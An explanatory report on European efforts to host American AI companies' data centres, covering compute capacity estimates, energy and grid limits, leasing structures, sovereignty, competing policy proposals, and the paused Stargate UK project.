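# Inviting American AI companies to build data centres in Europe: regulation, energy and sovereignty

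## What is being built, by whom, and Europe's share

European governments are competing to host the data centres on which American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google train and run AI. Supporters expect investment and growth, and hope the US government would find it harder to cut Europe off from AI systems that run in Europe. Critics object to the electricity the sites consume, fear that governments will soften their rules to attract them, and think Europe already depends too much on American firms.

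The dispute is about compute, meaning the chips, buildings and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Europe has rather little of it. The countries trying to attract American AI companies, including Britain, France and Germany, are middle powers with economic and diplomatic weight but no frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable models) comparable to those of the United States or China.

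### What the buildings contain

An AI data centre looks like a group of warehouses with a lot of cooling equipment. Inside, metal cabinets called racks, each a little over two metres tall, are full of specialised chips called GPUs. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat from an AI rack, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors, either by evaporating water or with air-cooled chillers, which use much less water. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site power plants, or both, with diesel generators as backup. The plans for one of the sites Amazon is building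 for Anthropic include 238 of these generators.

The industry measures the size of data centres in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). Floor area is a poor guide because racks differ tenfold in power draw, and chip counts go out of date with each new generation. The availability of power also determines where companies can build. One gigawatt is roughly the average consumption of Seattle. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and calculated that 30 gigawatts would equal about 5 percent of average generation in the United States, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in Britain. A European country could still host a few very large sites, but a buildout on the American scale would overwhelm its grid.

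Some megawatt figures for data centres cover only the computers (IT power), while others cover the whole facility, which Epoch AI puts 20 to 50 percent higher because of cooling and other overheads. Both measure capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because chips sit idle or need maintenance.

A site's purpose matters as much as its size. It can be used for training, which produces a model, or inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. In training, thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections, and companies prefer to put them in one place. Epoch AI guessed, without much confidence, that this would remain the norm for about two years. Spreading a training run over several sites adds points of failure, but it also lets a company use spare power wherever it finds some. Inference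 is easier to divide because each user's request can be handled independently.

Whether inference has to be near its users is more disputed. The European Data Centre Association expects inference to pull capacity back towards cities because many applications cannot tolerate delay, according to Enlit World's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*, which summarises the association's 2026 report. For chatbots, though, distance adds little to the wait. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York, whereas a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. At the same speed, a 6,000-kilometre Atlantic crossing takes 30 milliseconds, which nobody waiting for a written answer would notice. Grimm, in *Building liberal compute*, an essay in favour of hosting American companies, concedes that they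 can serve Europe from the United States today, and bases the case for nearness on voice conversation and other more seamless uses. Nearness is therefore a weak reason to build in Europe now, though it may become a better one.

### Who builds, owns and rents

Several firms are usually involved in what headlines call "an OpenAI data centre". A landowner sells or leases the plot. A developer obtains the permits, applies for a grid connection and constructs the building. A cloud company then installs the chips. This company may be a hyperscaler, a very large firm such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that builds or leases data centres worldwide. It may also be a neocloud, a newer firm such as Britain's Nscale that rents out AI chips in data centres it builds or leases. The chips often come from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also use their own designs. The grid operator determines how much power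 the site gets and when. The government grants or refuses planning permission, and may offer help with land, taxes or electricity to attract the project.

None of this gets financed without an anchor tenant, a customer whose commitment to rent capacity persuades investors to pay for the rest. Sometimes even the tenant needs a guarantor. Grimm notes in *Compute für alle* that such projects often depend on a financial backstop from a company the size of Google or Amazon. According to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026), Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centres, with a combined capacity of over a gigawatt, and wanted Google to back the lease payments.

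Frontier AI companies drive data centre construction in the United States, as the policy institute interface points out. Europe has few such customers, and its one leading AI developer is the French company Mistral. A European government that wants a very large site therefore tends to look for an American tenant.

The American company's role in the project can vary widely. It may own the site, as Microsoft owns its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta. Companies that own sites on that scale are mostly hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even hyperscalers rent a lot of space in Europe, where they own only a fraction of the data centres in operation, according to Analysys Mason's *Hyperscalers are building and leasing high-power data centre campuses* (2026).

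OpenAI and Anthropic are more often tenants. Epoch AI notes in its database of chip owners that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe built the complex, Oracle owns it and OpenAI uses it. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana, and Anthropic uses it.

AI companies can lease computing capacity for short periods. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus supercomputers for $1.25 billion a month under a 180-day lease, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. This is an American contract, and a European one might run for many years, but it shows why it is worth asking how long a lease will last.

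In other cases, the American company may be only a prospective customer that has announced plans to rent capacity but has not yet committed to pay for it. Stargate UK, a high-profile investment associated with OpenAI, was later paused.

### Europe's share of world compute

Most published estimates give Europe about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, but they do not all count the same thing.

Several estimates of Europe's share go back to a database of GPU clusters. In May 2025 Epoch AI located about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also gives the United States 75 percent. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?*, a commentary on Epoch's release, derives a European share of 4.8 percent from it and adds that the researchers had tracked only some 20 percent of data centres.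 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, gives nearly the same split, with about 5 percent for the EU. Taken literally, that EU figure excludes Britain and Norway, two of the countries keenest to host data centres.

Grimm gives shares of 74 percent for the United States, 14 percent for China and 6 percent for Europe, without a source or a unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the quantitative part of a scenario about Europe and AI, puts Europe's current share at roughly 5 percent, down from the 6 to 7 percent that analysts reported for early 2025, so Grimm's European figure may be older.

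The newest estimate, made by Epoch AI in October 2026, instead traces chips through customs records. It puts 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

| Account | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025; European share from Silicon Continent | Performance of known GPU clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | 4.8% |
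| Grimm | "Compute", unit not stated | 74% | 14% | 6% |
| Europe 2031 | Gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity | – | about 11% | about 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI chips since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% | – |

The gap between 4.8 and 6 percent is probably smaller than the error in either number. China's share depends far more on the unit. Europe 2031 puts it at 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. China's share is lower in H100-equivalents because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Europe and the United States use the same hardware, so the comparison between them holds in either unit. For comparison, Europe produces about a quarter of world GDP.

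Europe's data centres had 14,784 megawatts of IT power in 2025, up from 10,539 in 2023, according to European Data Centre Association figures reported by Enlit World. This total covers data centres of every kind, most of which do ordinary cloud and corporate computing. For AI sites of 10 megawatts and above, Europe 2031 forecasts a total of about 2,000 megawatts by the end of 2026.

The same forecast puts Europe at almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, assuming companies build most of what they have announced. Even then, Europe's share would stay slightly above 5 percent, because other regions are building too. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026), which draws on Europe 2031's mapping, gives France 2.4 gigawatts by 2031, or 35 percent of the continent's total. That implies under 7 gigawatts for Europe, about a third of the forecast's figure. The plans are also uncertain, because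 ten of the 101 projects account for more than half of the planned capacity and a few cancellations would change the total substantially. The EU's separate target of tripling its data centres' capacity has not yet added to what exists.

The five largest AI data centres in the world by IT power are all American, according to the latest list from Epoch AI. Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest at 1,246 megawatts, followed by New Carlisle at 1,037, Abilene at 824, a Meta site at 676 and a Microsoft site at 636. These figures are estimates of what is already running, not what the owners have promised. In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appeared to contain less computing power than New Carlisle alone. That seems somewhat inconsistent with the forecast European total of 2 gigawatts, though the forecast is for December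 and includes many small sites.

Europe's own large sites were mostly planned or under construction in the first half of 2026. Grimm lists a 230-megawatt facility that Nscale was building in Norway, a 720-megawatt project in Northumberland where the site was being prepared, and Mistral's target of 200 megawatts by 2027. Europe 2031 expects gigawatt-scale sites in France and Portugal by 2031. A one-gigawatt site would rank third in the world today, but it would rank lower in 2031 if American growth continues. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the size of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

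### The search for small sites

American companies have also considered smaller sites in Europe. *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals* (Santos, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had explored agreements for 20 to 30 megawatts in Britain and the Nordic countries, and that OpenAI had been evaluating similar ones in the Nordics. Both had also discussed deals of that size in the United States. At 100 kilowatts a rack, 20 to 30 megawatts can power at most 200 to 300 racks, or some 14,000 to 22,000 GPUs. It would take around forty such sites to match New Carlisle.

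The motive seems to be speed. Jabez Tan of the consultancy Structure Research told reporters that a few megawatts at a site that already has power can be more practical than a long wait for one large block. This matters more in Europe than in most places because land and power are so scarce there. Industry experts surveyed by Roland Berger (*AI infrastructure*, 2026) ranked access to the grid among the main barriers to building in Europe, along with energy costs, regulation and the shortage of sites.

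Small sites also suit inference, which is growing. Santos cites projections from the property firm JLL that inference will rise from 9 percent of data-centre workloads in 2025 to 37 percent in 2030, while training will fall from 14 percent to 13. Ordinary computing makes up the remainder. If that is right, a country without a gigawatt of spare power could still host data centres for inference.

The evidence for the search is thinner than the number of articles about it suggests. The story came from CNBC. *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, a Chinese-language summary by 李, attributes the claim about Anthropic to four unnamed people, two of whom also spoke about OpenAI. OpenAI said it was building a diversified portfolio of compute and would not discuss particular talks. Anthropic declined to comment. The talks were about renting, and they had not produced a European lease at the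 time.

### Sovereignty over compute

Politicians who want data centres at home often say they want sovereignty, by which they mean control over the hardware. Control depends on where the hardware is, who operates it, who supplies it and whose law binds its users. A single site can be domestic in some of these respects and foreign in others.

In a hypothetical 50-megawatt data centre outside Gothenburg, a Swedish pension fund owns the land and the building, a French neocloud runs the site with Nvidia chips, and an American AI company rents all of it.

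The site is in Sweden, so Sweden can tax and inspect it, and could switch off its electricity in an emergency. The operator is French, so the people with the keys and passwords answer to a company inside the EU.

The chip supplier is American, so Europe has little control over supply. In a dispute with Washington, the installed chips would keep working, but the operator could not count on replacing them or adding more. In May 2025 the US government rescinded a general rule on exports of advanced chips. The Future Society explains that this left the government free to settle each country's access through bilateral deals and individual licences.

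Swedish and EU law apply to the building and the firm that runs it, while American law still applies to the tenant. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points to the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities compel a US company to hand over data wherever it stores them. Export controls, or restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, can also apply to the tenant's models, even when the chips running them are in Gothenburg.

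If a Swedish hospital group took over the lease, American law would lose most of its reach over the data, but the chips would still be American. If instead an American hyperscaler bought the French operator, the operator and much of the governing law would become American, even though the equipment in the building stayed the same. Much of Europe already has something close to this last arrangement. According to the Centre for Future Generations, three American hyperscalers control over 65 percent of the European market.

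## The arguments for and against inviting American AI companies

Europe could respond to this dependence by trying to build everything itself. Grimm recommends nearly the reverse. European governments should invite American AI companies to put more of their chips in Europe, and clear the way with fast permits and grid connections. The argument, which runs through *Building liberal compute* and *Compute für alle*, has five premises:

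1. Europe's economies and armed forces will need frontier AI, so losing access would be devastating.
2. No European company needs enough compute to fill a very large site.
3. American AI companies need more capacity and would put some of it in Europe.
4. Once several of them run their models in Europe, Washington would find it harder to cut Europe off.
5. Europe can bear the costs.

### Does Europe need frontier AI, and could it make its own?

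Europe may not need the very best models. Some developers release open models, which anyone can download and run. The Future Society notes in *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) that guaranteed access to the frontier matters less if good open models keep appearing. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, conceded part of this in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, saying that it hardly matters if an American rival discovers a new material a few months earlier when the material takes 24 months to reach the production line anyway.

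Leicht answers that those 24 months will shrink as AI speeds up design and manufacturing. A firm that always starts a few months earlier also gets its test results earlier, can patent first, and puts what it learns into the next version. Its lead in products could therefore grow even if the lead in models stays constant. This is plausible, but it is a forecast. The need for early access to new models is easiest to justify in cybersecurity, where an attacker can use a new capability on the day it arrives.

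Access would be worth most to countries that own what AI cannot replace. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the world's labour, factories and raw materials lie outside the United States. If competition between AI companies lowers the price of their models, much of the gain should go to the owners of those inputs. Grimm makes the same point about German robot manufacturers. This argument holds only while several AI companies compete, which is another reason to host several rather than one.

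Grimm argues that Europe has no large enough customer of its own, and cites the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which have stalled because companies like Siemens and SAP do not need that much compute. Europe and its allies could instead create the demand by developing their own frontier model. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for each six months of delay, and considers it the only certain protection against a cut-off. But the project would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its engineers would at first rely on American coding agents. Washington could withhold both. Leicht also doubts that any government would agree to pay. The plan is a weak objection to Grimm because, for its first few years, it would depend on American goodwill at least as much as hosting American companies does.

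### Would the companies come?

American AI companies are short of compute, and building data centres in the US is getting harder. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), describes strained grids and proposals to block new data centres even in states that used to welcome them, such as Virginia and Georgia. Leicht adds that, for political reasons, companies may not want all their inference under one government.

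But the companies want speed more than anything else from a host country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. An American site is worth about $10 billion, and each year of delay costs it some $550 million, because a full site would earn nearly $200 million a month at first. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, at $441 million. They estimate that it takes 22 months to get from project approval to the first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Of the four European countries in the model, only Finland ranks in the top five. France and Britain are in the bottom half, and Germany is last.

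These timelines are judgements based on a limited number of reference projects, and they leave out early planning and land permits. Including those stages may make Europe look worse. *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) cites a European Commission figure of more than 48 months on average for permits and energy authorisations.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours, the podcast Reed hosts, that a country with a strong offer would deliver about a gigawatt in one to two years. None of the four European countries appears to build even a site a tenth of that size so quickly. Grimm replies that Germany can build quickly when it wants to, citing its first liquefied natural gas terminal, which took ten months, and Tesla's factory in Brandenburg, which took two and a half years. The terminal does show what a determined government can do, but the factory took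 longer than Leicht's one to two years.

The Gulf states were the obvious place for American AI companies to build abroad until the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Its military has also threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover.

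Europe now looks better by comparison, as Grimm concludes, but the effect may be modest. In the model, a site in the Emirates is worth only 1.7 percent less than an American one if the war delays construction by six months and raises costs somewhat. A longer war, with a year's delay and higher costs, widens the gap to 7.8 percent and drops the Emirates to sixth place. Even then, a company that gave up on Abu Dhabi would have better options than Germany, including Finland and Canada.

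### How hosting might protect access

Grimm expects that hosting several American companies would protect Europe, because a US government that wanted to restrict Europe would have to disrupt several American businesses at once. Leicht sets out a more specific exchange, called compute-for-access. A country helps a company build a data centre quickly, and in return the company promises in writing to sell that country's businesses the same models it sells to American ones. If Washington later considers a restriction, the company has a reason to lobby for an exemption, because its contracts and expensive buildings are at stake.

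Leicht prefers contracts with companies because Washington can reopen agreements between governments over unrelated matters. It did so with Britain when it brought food safety standards into technology talks. But as of June 2026, no data centre deal guaranteed access. Leicht explains that Norway negotiated before access had become an urgent concern, and that the Emirates had enough trouble getting permission to import the chips.

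Reed objected that companies would be powerless in a crisis if the US government ordered them to stop. Leicht replied that the contract mainly insures against commercial discrimination, in which American firms get a model and foreign firms do not. For the most sensitive models, a host would also have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China. This is a large concession, because it means the contract is weakest when Washington invokes national security, as it did in the June 2026 export order that cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models.

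Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that a host could also threaten to shut down the data centre if a company broke its promise. Countries that together held 10 percent of the world's inference compute could push up prices everywhere by taking it offline, much as oil exporters with single-digit shares of world supply have done. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also make the comparison with OPEC.

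A country needs a large share of the world's compute to gain this kind of power. In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Leicht put the threshold at very roughly 5 percent, thought that the Emirates and perhaps Saudi Arabia could reach it, and described most other countries' plans as too small to serve any clear strategy. Europe as a whole already has about 5 percent but no obvious leverage, probably because the capacity is scattered among many countries and owners and no single government can switch it off. A shutdown would also hurt the host's own users and deter future investors, so the threat is believable only in an extreme crisis.

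The US government could block new versions of the AI models running in European data centres, a milder step than shutting the sites down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model running in a local data centre becomes outdated unless its developer keeps updating it.

Shamir and Negele, writing for RAND Europe, propose a more ambitious goal, "strategic indispensability". The EU would build infrastructure that others need and use it to bargain, instead of trying to control every layer of AI technology. They do not think that having data centres in Europe is enough to bring sovereignty. The chips would still be American, leading companies might keep using clouds outside the EU, and in the Emirates and Malaysia many of the gains have gone abroad.

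They respond by suggesting that the EU aim for 10 percent of the world's AI compute by 2028 and 15 percent by 2030. By RAND's projections, the 2028 target means about 18 gigawatts, roughly nine times what Europe 2031 expected the whole continent to have at the end of 2026. The 2030 target is hard to define in gigawatts because forecasts of the world total differ so much. It would be 49 gigawatts if the world reaches the 327 gigawatts that RAND projected, but little more than 15 if the total is closer to the 100 gigawatts that Phillips-Robins and colleagues take from Epoch AI.

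The Carnegie proposal, by contrast, is mainly meant to keep China or the Gulf states from taking the lead in AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States and other democracies to pool their land, electricity and capital, and to fast-track investment in one another's AI infrastructure. Joining might bring Europe more chips and more say over common rules, but a coalition led by the United States would offer Europe little protection against the US government.

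| Proposal | Who would act | What Europe would offer | What it would hope to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm | National governments | Fast permits, power and grid connections | Several American companies running models in Europe |
| Leicht | National governments, dealing with companies | A very large site within about two years | A contract for the same models as the American market |
| Shamir and Negele | The EU | Special zones with approval in, for example, 120 days | Bargaining power from 15 percent of world compute |
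| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Allied democracies, including the United States | Faster building and shared resources | Influence within an American-led coalition |

These plans are partly compatible. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends several overlapping import deals rather than relying on hosting alone, with domestic models a step below the frontier as a fallback.

The Future Society examined the benefits supporters claim and found that most depend on six unanswered questions. These concern the future value of frontier AI, the market for compute, the form the buildout should take, the consent of foreign governments and companies, Europe's ability to build, and whether hosting would give Europe leverage at all. Some of the answers conflict. For example, if security is poor, companies may refuse to keep a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in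 Europe for fear of theft, but better security costs money and probably causes delays, and the companies care most about speed. On leverage, The Future Society asks whether Europe could act as one and how much power it would have while the chips and models remain foreign, questions that nobody has answered with a real case.

### A refuge from Washington

Grimm also suggests that European data centres could one day protect the American companies themselves. The idea comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026. According to Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

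Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to agree, according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). When the deadline passed, Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

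The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked the wider bans. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic then asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

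Some Europeans saw a chance to bring all of Anthropic to Europe. Grimm thinks this very unlikely, and Leicht gives three reasons. Anthropic had about a million chips coming online at a single Amazon project, whereas the EU's entire network of public supercomputers had roughly 57,000. If Anthropic moved abroad, Washington could use export controls to stop it from using its American data centres. Leaving would also have disrupted its plan to sell shares in the United States, ideally before OpenAI did. Leicht opposes even a public offer, because Anthropic would have to reject it loudly to avoid further punishment. The offer would also give Anthropic no bargaining power, since everyone in Washington knows it cannot leave.

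Grimm's alternative is an "escape valve", meaning enough compute in Europe for a company to keep some independence if its own government tried to coerce it. Grimm calls such coercion unlikely, and Anthropic's dispute with the US government offers little support for the escape valve. The government targeted Anthropic's customers, and a data centre in Norway would not have brought them back. Contracts with European governments, which Leicht recommends offering, would have helped more.

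The dispute also gives companies a motive to spread their compute across several countries, which supports the case for compute-for-access. But that case relies on American companies lobbying for their European hosts, and an administration willing to blacklist a leading AI company may not listen when that company lobbies for Europe.

### Who gains and who pays

The remaining premise is that Europe can bear the costs. The companies probably can. Electricity often costs twice as much in Europe as in the United States, but in the Carnegie model it generally amounts to less than a tenth of an American site's revenue. Whether the public can bear the costs depends partly on what Europe gets besides access.

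Grimm expects Europeans to learn how to build large data centres and then to build some for their own researchers. They learn more when a European company such as Nscale builds for an American tenant than when a hyperscaler brings its own designs and engineers.

Grimm also argues that robots will need compute nearby, since they may have to query a model continuously. At the signal speed Epoch AI uses, a round trip across the Atlantic takes about 60 milliseconds, a delay that could matter for a moving robot. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect growing demand from driverless cars and live translation, but note that some of these systems can run on chips in the device itself. Grimm's argument therefore depends on whether engineers design robots to rely on remote models or onboard chips.

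Leicht argues that if AI replaces workers, governments will lose income tax and need a share of AI companies' profits instead. Leicht admits that a country would have to offer sizeable tax breaks to attract those profits, which would shrink the gain.

The Future Society says a secure facility in Europe could help oversight by letting independent auditors examine frontier models without the developer losing control of the weights. That would take tens to a few hundred GPUs, so it is a weak reason to build gigawatts of data centres.

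### The case against

Opponents can also set out their case as premises:

1. The public pays for grids, land and tax breaks, while most of the profit goes to American companies.
2. American tenants take the power, sites and customers that European providers need in order to grow.
3. Governments compete for investment by weakening their rules.
4. Each new site makes Europe more dependent on the United States.

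Phillips-Robins and colleagues want more data centres but side with the critics on public costs, advising governments not to subsidise them. A site that gets power quickly earns enough without help. India has nonetheless offered a twenty-year tax holiday that could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a single 100-megawatt site. Governments that can provide power quickly have little need to offer subsidies, so the temptation to do so is greatest where connections are slow, as in Germany. Grimm concedes that few people work in data centres, and welcomes a German idea to base local taxes on a site's capital or revenue instead of its staff. That would give the municipality a meaningful share of the tax revenue, though it would not pay for power lines elsewhere.

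Grimm plays down the concern that American tenants crowd out European providers, arguing that Europe has no customer for the largest sites and that builders with European roots, such as Nscale and Nebius, can earn money from American tenants. This argument is fair for very large sites but weaker for grid connections, because a region with 200 spare megawatts cannot promise them to two customers. Mistral's entire target for 2027 is 200 megawatts. Leicht's proposals would tilt the market further towards American companies, with government contracts for their models and preferential access to Europe's chip-equipment suppliers, and Leicht expects "local champions" to revolt.

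The supporters' own proposals are good evidence that governments will come under pressure to relax rules. Leicht wants copyright and data-protection exemptions that would let companies train models at least as freely as in America, along with competitive corporate taxes and permission for on-site gas turbines. Grimm suggests easing environmental rules and reducing carbon pricing on gas power plants, and prefers to work through national governments because they decide faster than the EU. That approach makes a bidding contest more likely, since a company that dislikes Germany's terms can ask France for better ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see a similar danger in the taxation of AI agents, and suggest a joint agreement to prevent a race to the bottom.

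Pressure can also work without an open bargain. A government may decide not to make or enforce a rule because it fears losing investment. This is called anticipatory restraint, and it is hard to prove because a rule that nobody proposes leaves no record.

The Future Society reports that supporters predict the opposite. They think companies with a lot of money invested in European sites would have more reason to obey European law. Both predictions could be right at different times. Before construction, the company can walk away and the government is anxious to please it. Once the company has paid for the building and the chips, the government has more leverage. The company regains leverage when the chips need replacing, which the Carnegie model assumes will happen every four years.

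The remaining objection is that hosting American companies would make Europe more dependent on them. Grimm replies that Europeans will use American models whether they run in Bavaria or in Texas, so moving the hardware closer adds no dependence and may reduce it. This seems right for a single site, but critics worry about the cumulative effect. As hospitals and ministries build their systems around American models, and scarce power goes to the companies that supply them, switching to a European provider becomes more expensive. How much independence Europe would lose depends on what would otherwise happen to the electricity and the sites. The loss is small if they would go unused, but considerable if European providers would have used them.

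### Evidence that would count

Investment announcements are weak evidence for either side, because companies can withdraw and the size of a project does not show who benefits. A signed contract that guaranteed a host country the same models as the American market would be much better evidence for the supporters, especially if a European court could enforce it. An American restriction that exempted countries with large data centres but applied to similar countries without them would be stronger evidence still. If a restriction applied to both alike, it would seriously undermine Grimm's fourth premise. The third premise would look weak if companies kept cancelling projects after governments had given them what they asked for.

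The critics' case would be stronger if records showed that a government dropped or delayed a rule after a company said it might leave, or that a European provider lost a grid connection to an American tenant. Rising electricity bills near a data centre would support their case only if bills rose faster there than in comparable places without one. The strongest evidence against the critics would be a government that enforced a rule its American tenant opposed and kept the investment.

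Some outcomes would not settle the debate. For example, if the US government never restricts Europe's access again, supporters could credit the data centres, while critics could argue that the government did not want to lose its European customers anyway.

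## Stargate UK: a headline investment that was paused

In July 2025, OpenAI and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed to look for ways to work together. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and has no legal force. Under it, OpenAI would help identify "potential routes" to the government's infrastructure plans. This "may include exploring" a role in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government offers data-centre developers help with planning and electricity.

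Two months later, during President Trump's state visit, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK. Nscale would provide data centres with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI would run its models there for customers that need their computing done under British law, such as public services, banks and security agencies. One site would be Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. Offtake is a commitment to buy what a project produces, so OpenAI was still deciding whether to rent the chips. The UK government overstated this in its press release *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, which said that OpenAI would "take" them.

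The plan was small for the publicity it got. At 72 chips per rack and a little over 100 kilowatts per rack, 8,000 chips need about 11 megawatts. They would need 17 megawatts at the higher power per chip in Nscale's plans for another site, at Loughton in Essex. All 31,000 chips would need between 43 and 67 megawatts, less than a fifteenth of the power of the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses in Indiana.

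Stargate UK's timetable allowed less than seven months, whereas the Carnegie model assumes 34 months for a British site. OpenAI could have met that timetable only in a building that already had power. Cobalt Park has working data centres, as the region's mayor, Kim McGuinness, pointed out at the time.

### The headline sums

The government presented Stargate UK alongside £31 billion of investment by American technology firms, and some journalists ran the two together, as in TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* lists what the companies had pledged:

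| Company | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22bn | AI infrastructure and running costs |
| Google | £5bn | Two years of capital spending, research and engineering |
| CoreWeave | £1.5bn | AI data-centre capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | £1.4bn | Its British business, to 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | over £1bn | AI compute, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £0.5bn | Data centres for businesses |
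| Scale AI | £39m | Its London headquarters and staff |
| Stargate UK | none given | Up to 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later |

The items with a price add up to £31.4 billion, so Stargate UK seems to have contributed nothing to the total, and pausing it did not reduce that figure. Much of the rest is not new construction. Google's sum includes research at Google DeepMind, and the Hertfordshire data centre Google mentions was just opening. The total also includes AI Pathfinder, a British company.

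On the same day, the government created the North East AI Growth Zone, made up of Cobalt Park and a site at Blyth in Northumberland, and valued it at up to £30 billion. The American investment firm Blackstone was to provide £10 billion of this for Blyth. The other £20 billion was "potential" money from unnamed future partners. Even the £10 billion is a little uncertain, because ministers called it "committed" while Blackstone's European chairman called it "projected".

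### What the Guardian found

The Guardian investigated these projects in March and July 2026. Its March findings are mostly about Loughton, where Nscale had promised to install 23,040 Nvidia chips for Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026), which summarises both investigations, reporter Aisha Down went to the site and found a working scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. Nscale had said it had bought the land, but land records still showed another owner. The government had also announced a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed.

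DSIT admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Companies had supplied the figures themselves, including the £14 billion of private commitments that the government cited when it published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The Guardian called the results "phantom investments".

In July, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before the announcement. Nobody had applied for planning permission or started building at Cobalt Park.

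The missing visit matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI had only offered to consider renting, and a prospective tenant can leave the choice of site to the developer. The unsigned contract and the unchecked totals are more serious, because the government used them as evidence that its policy was working. "Phantom" is probably too strong a word for the Loughton site, though, because The Next Web's *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on* reports that Nscale had planning permission there by the summer.

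### The pause, and two explanations for it

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. The company said it still saw "huge potential" in British AI and would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). The government replied that it was continuing to work with OpenAI and other leading AI companies (Reuters, *OpenAI pauses UK data centre project over regulation, costs*, 2026).

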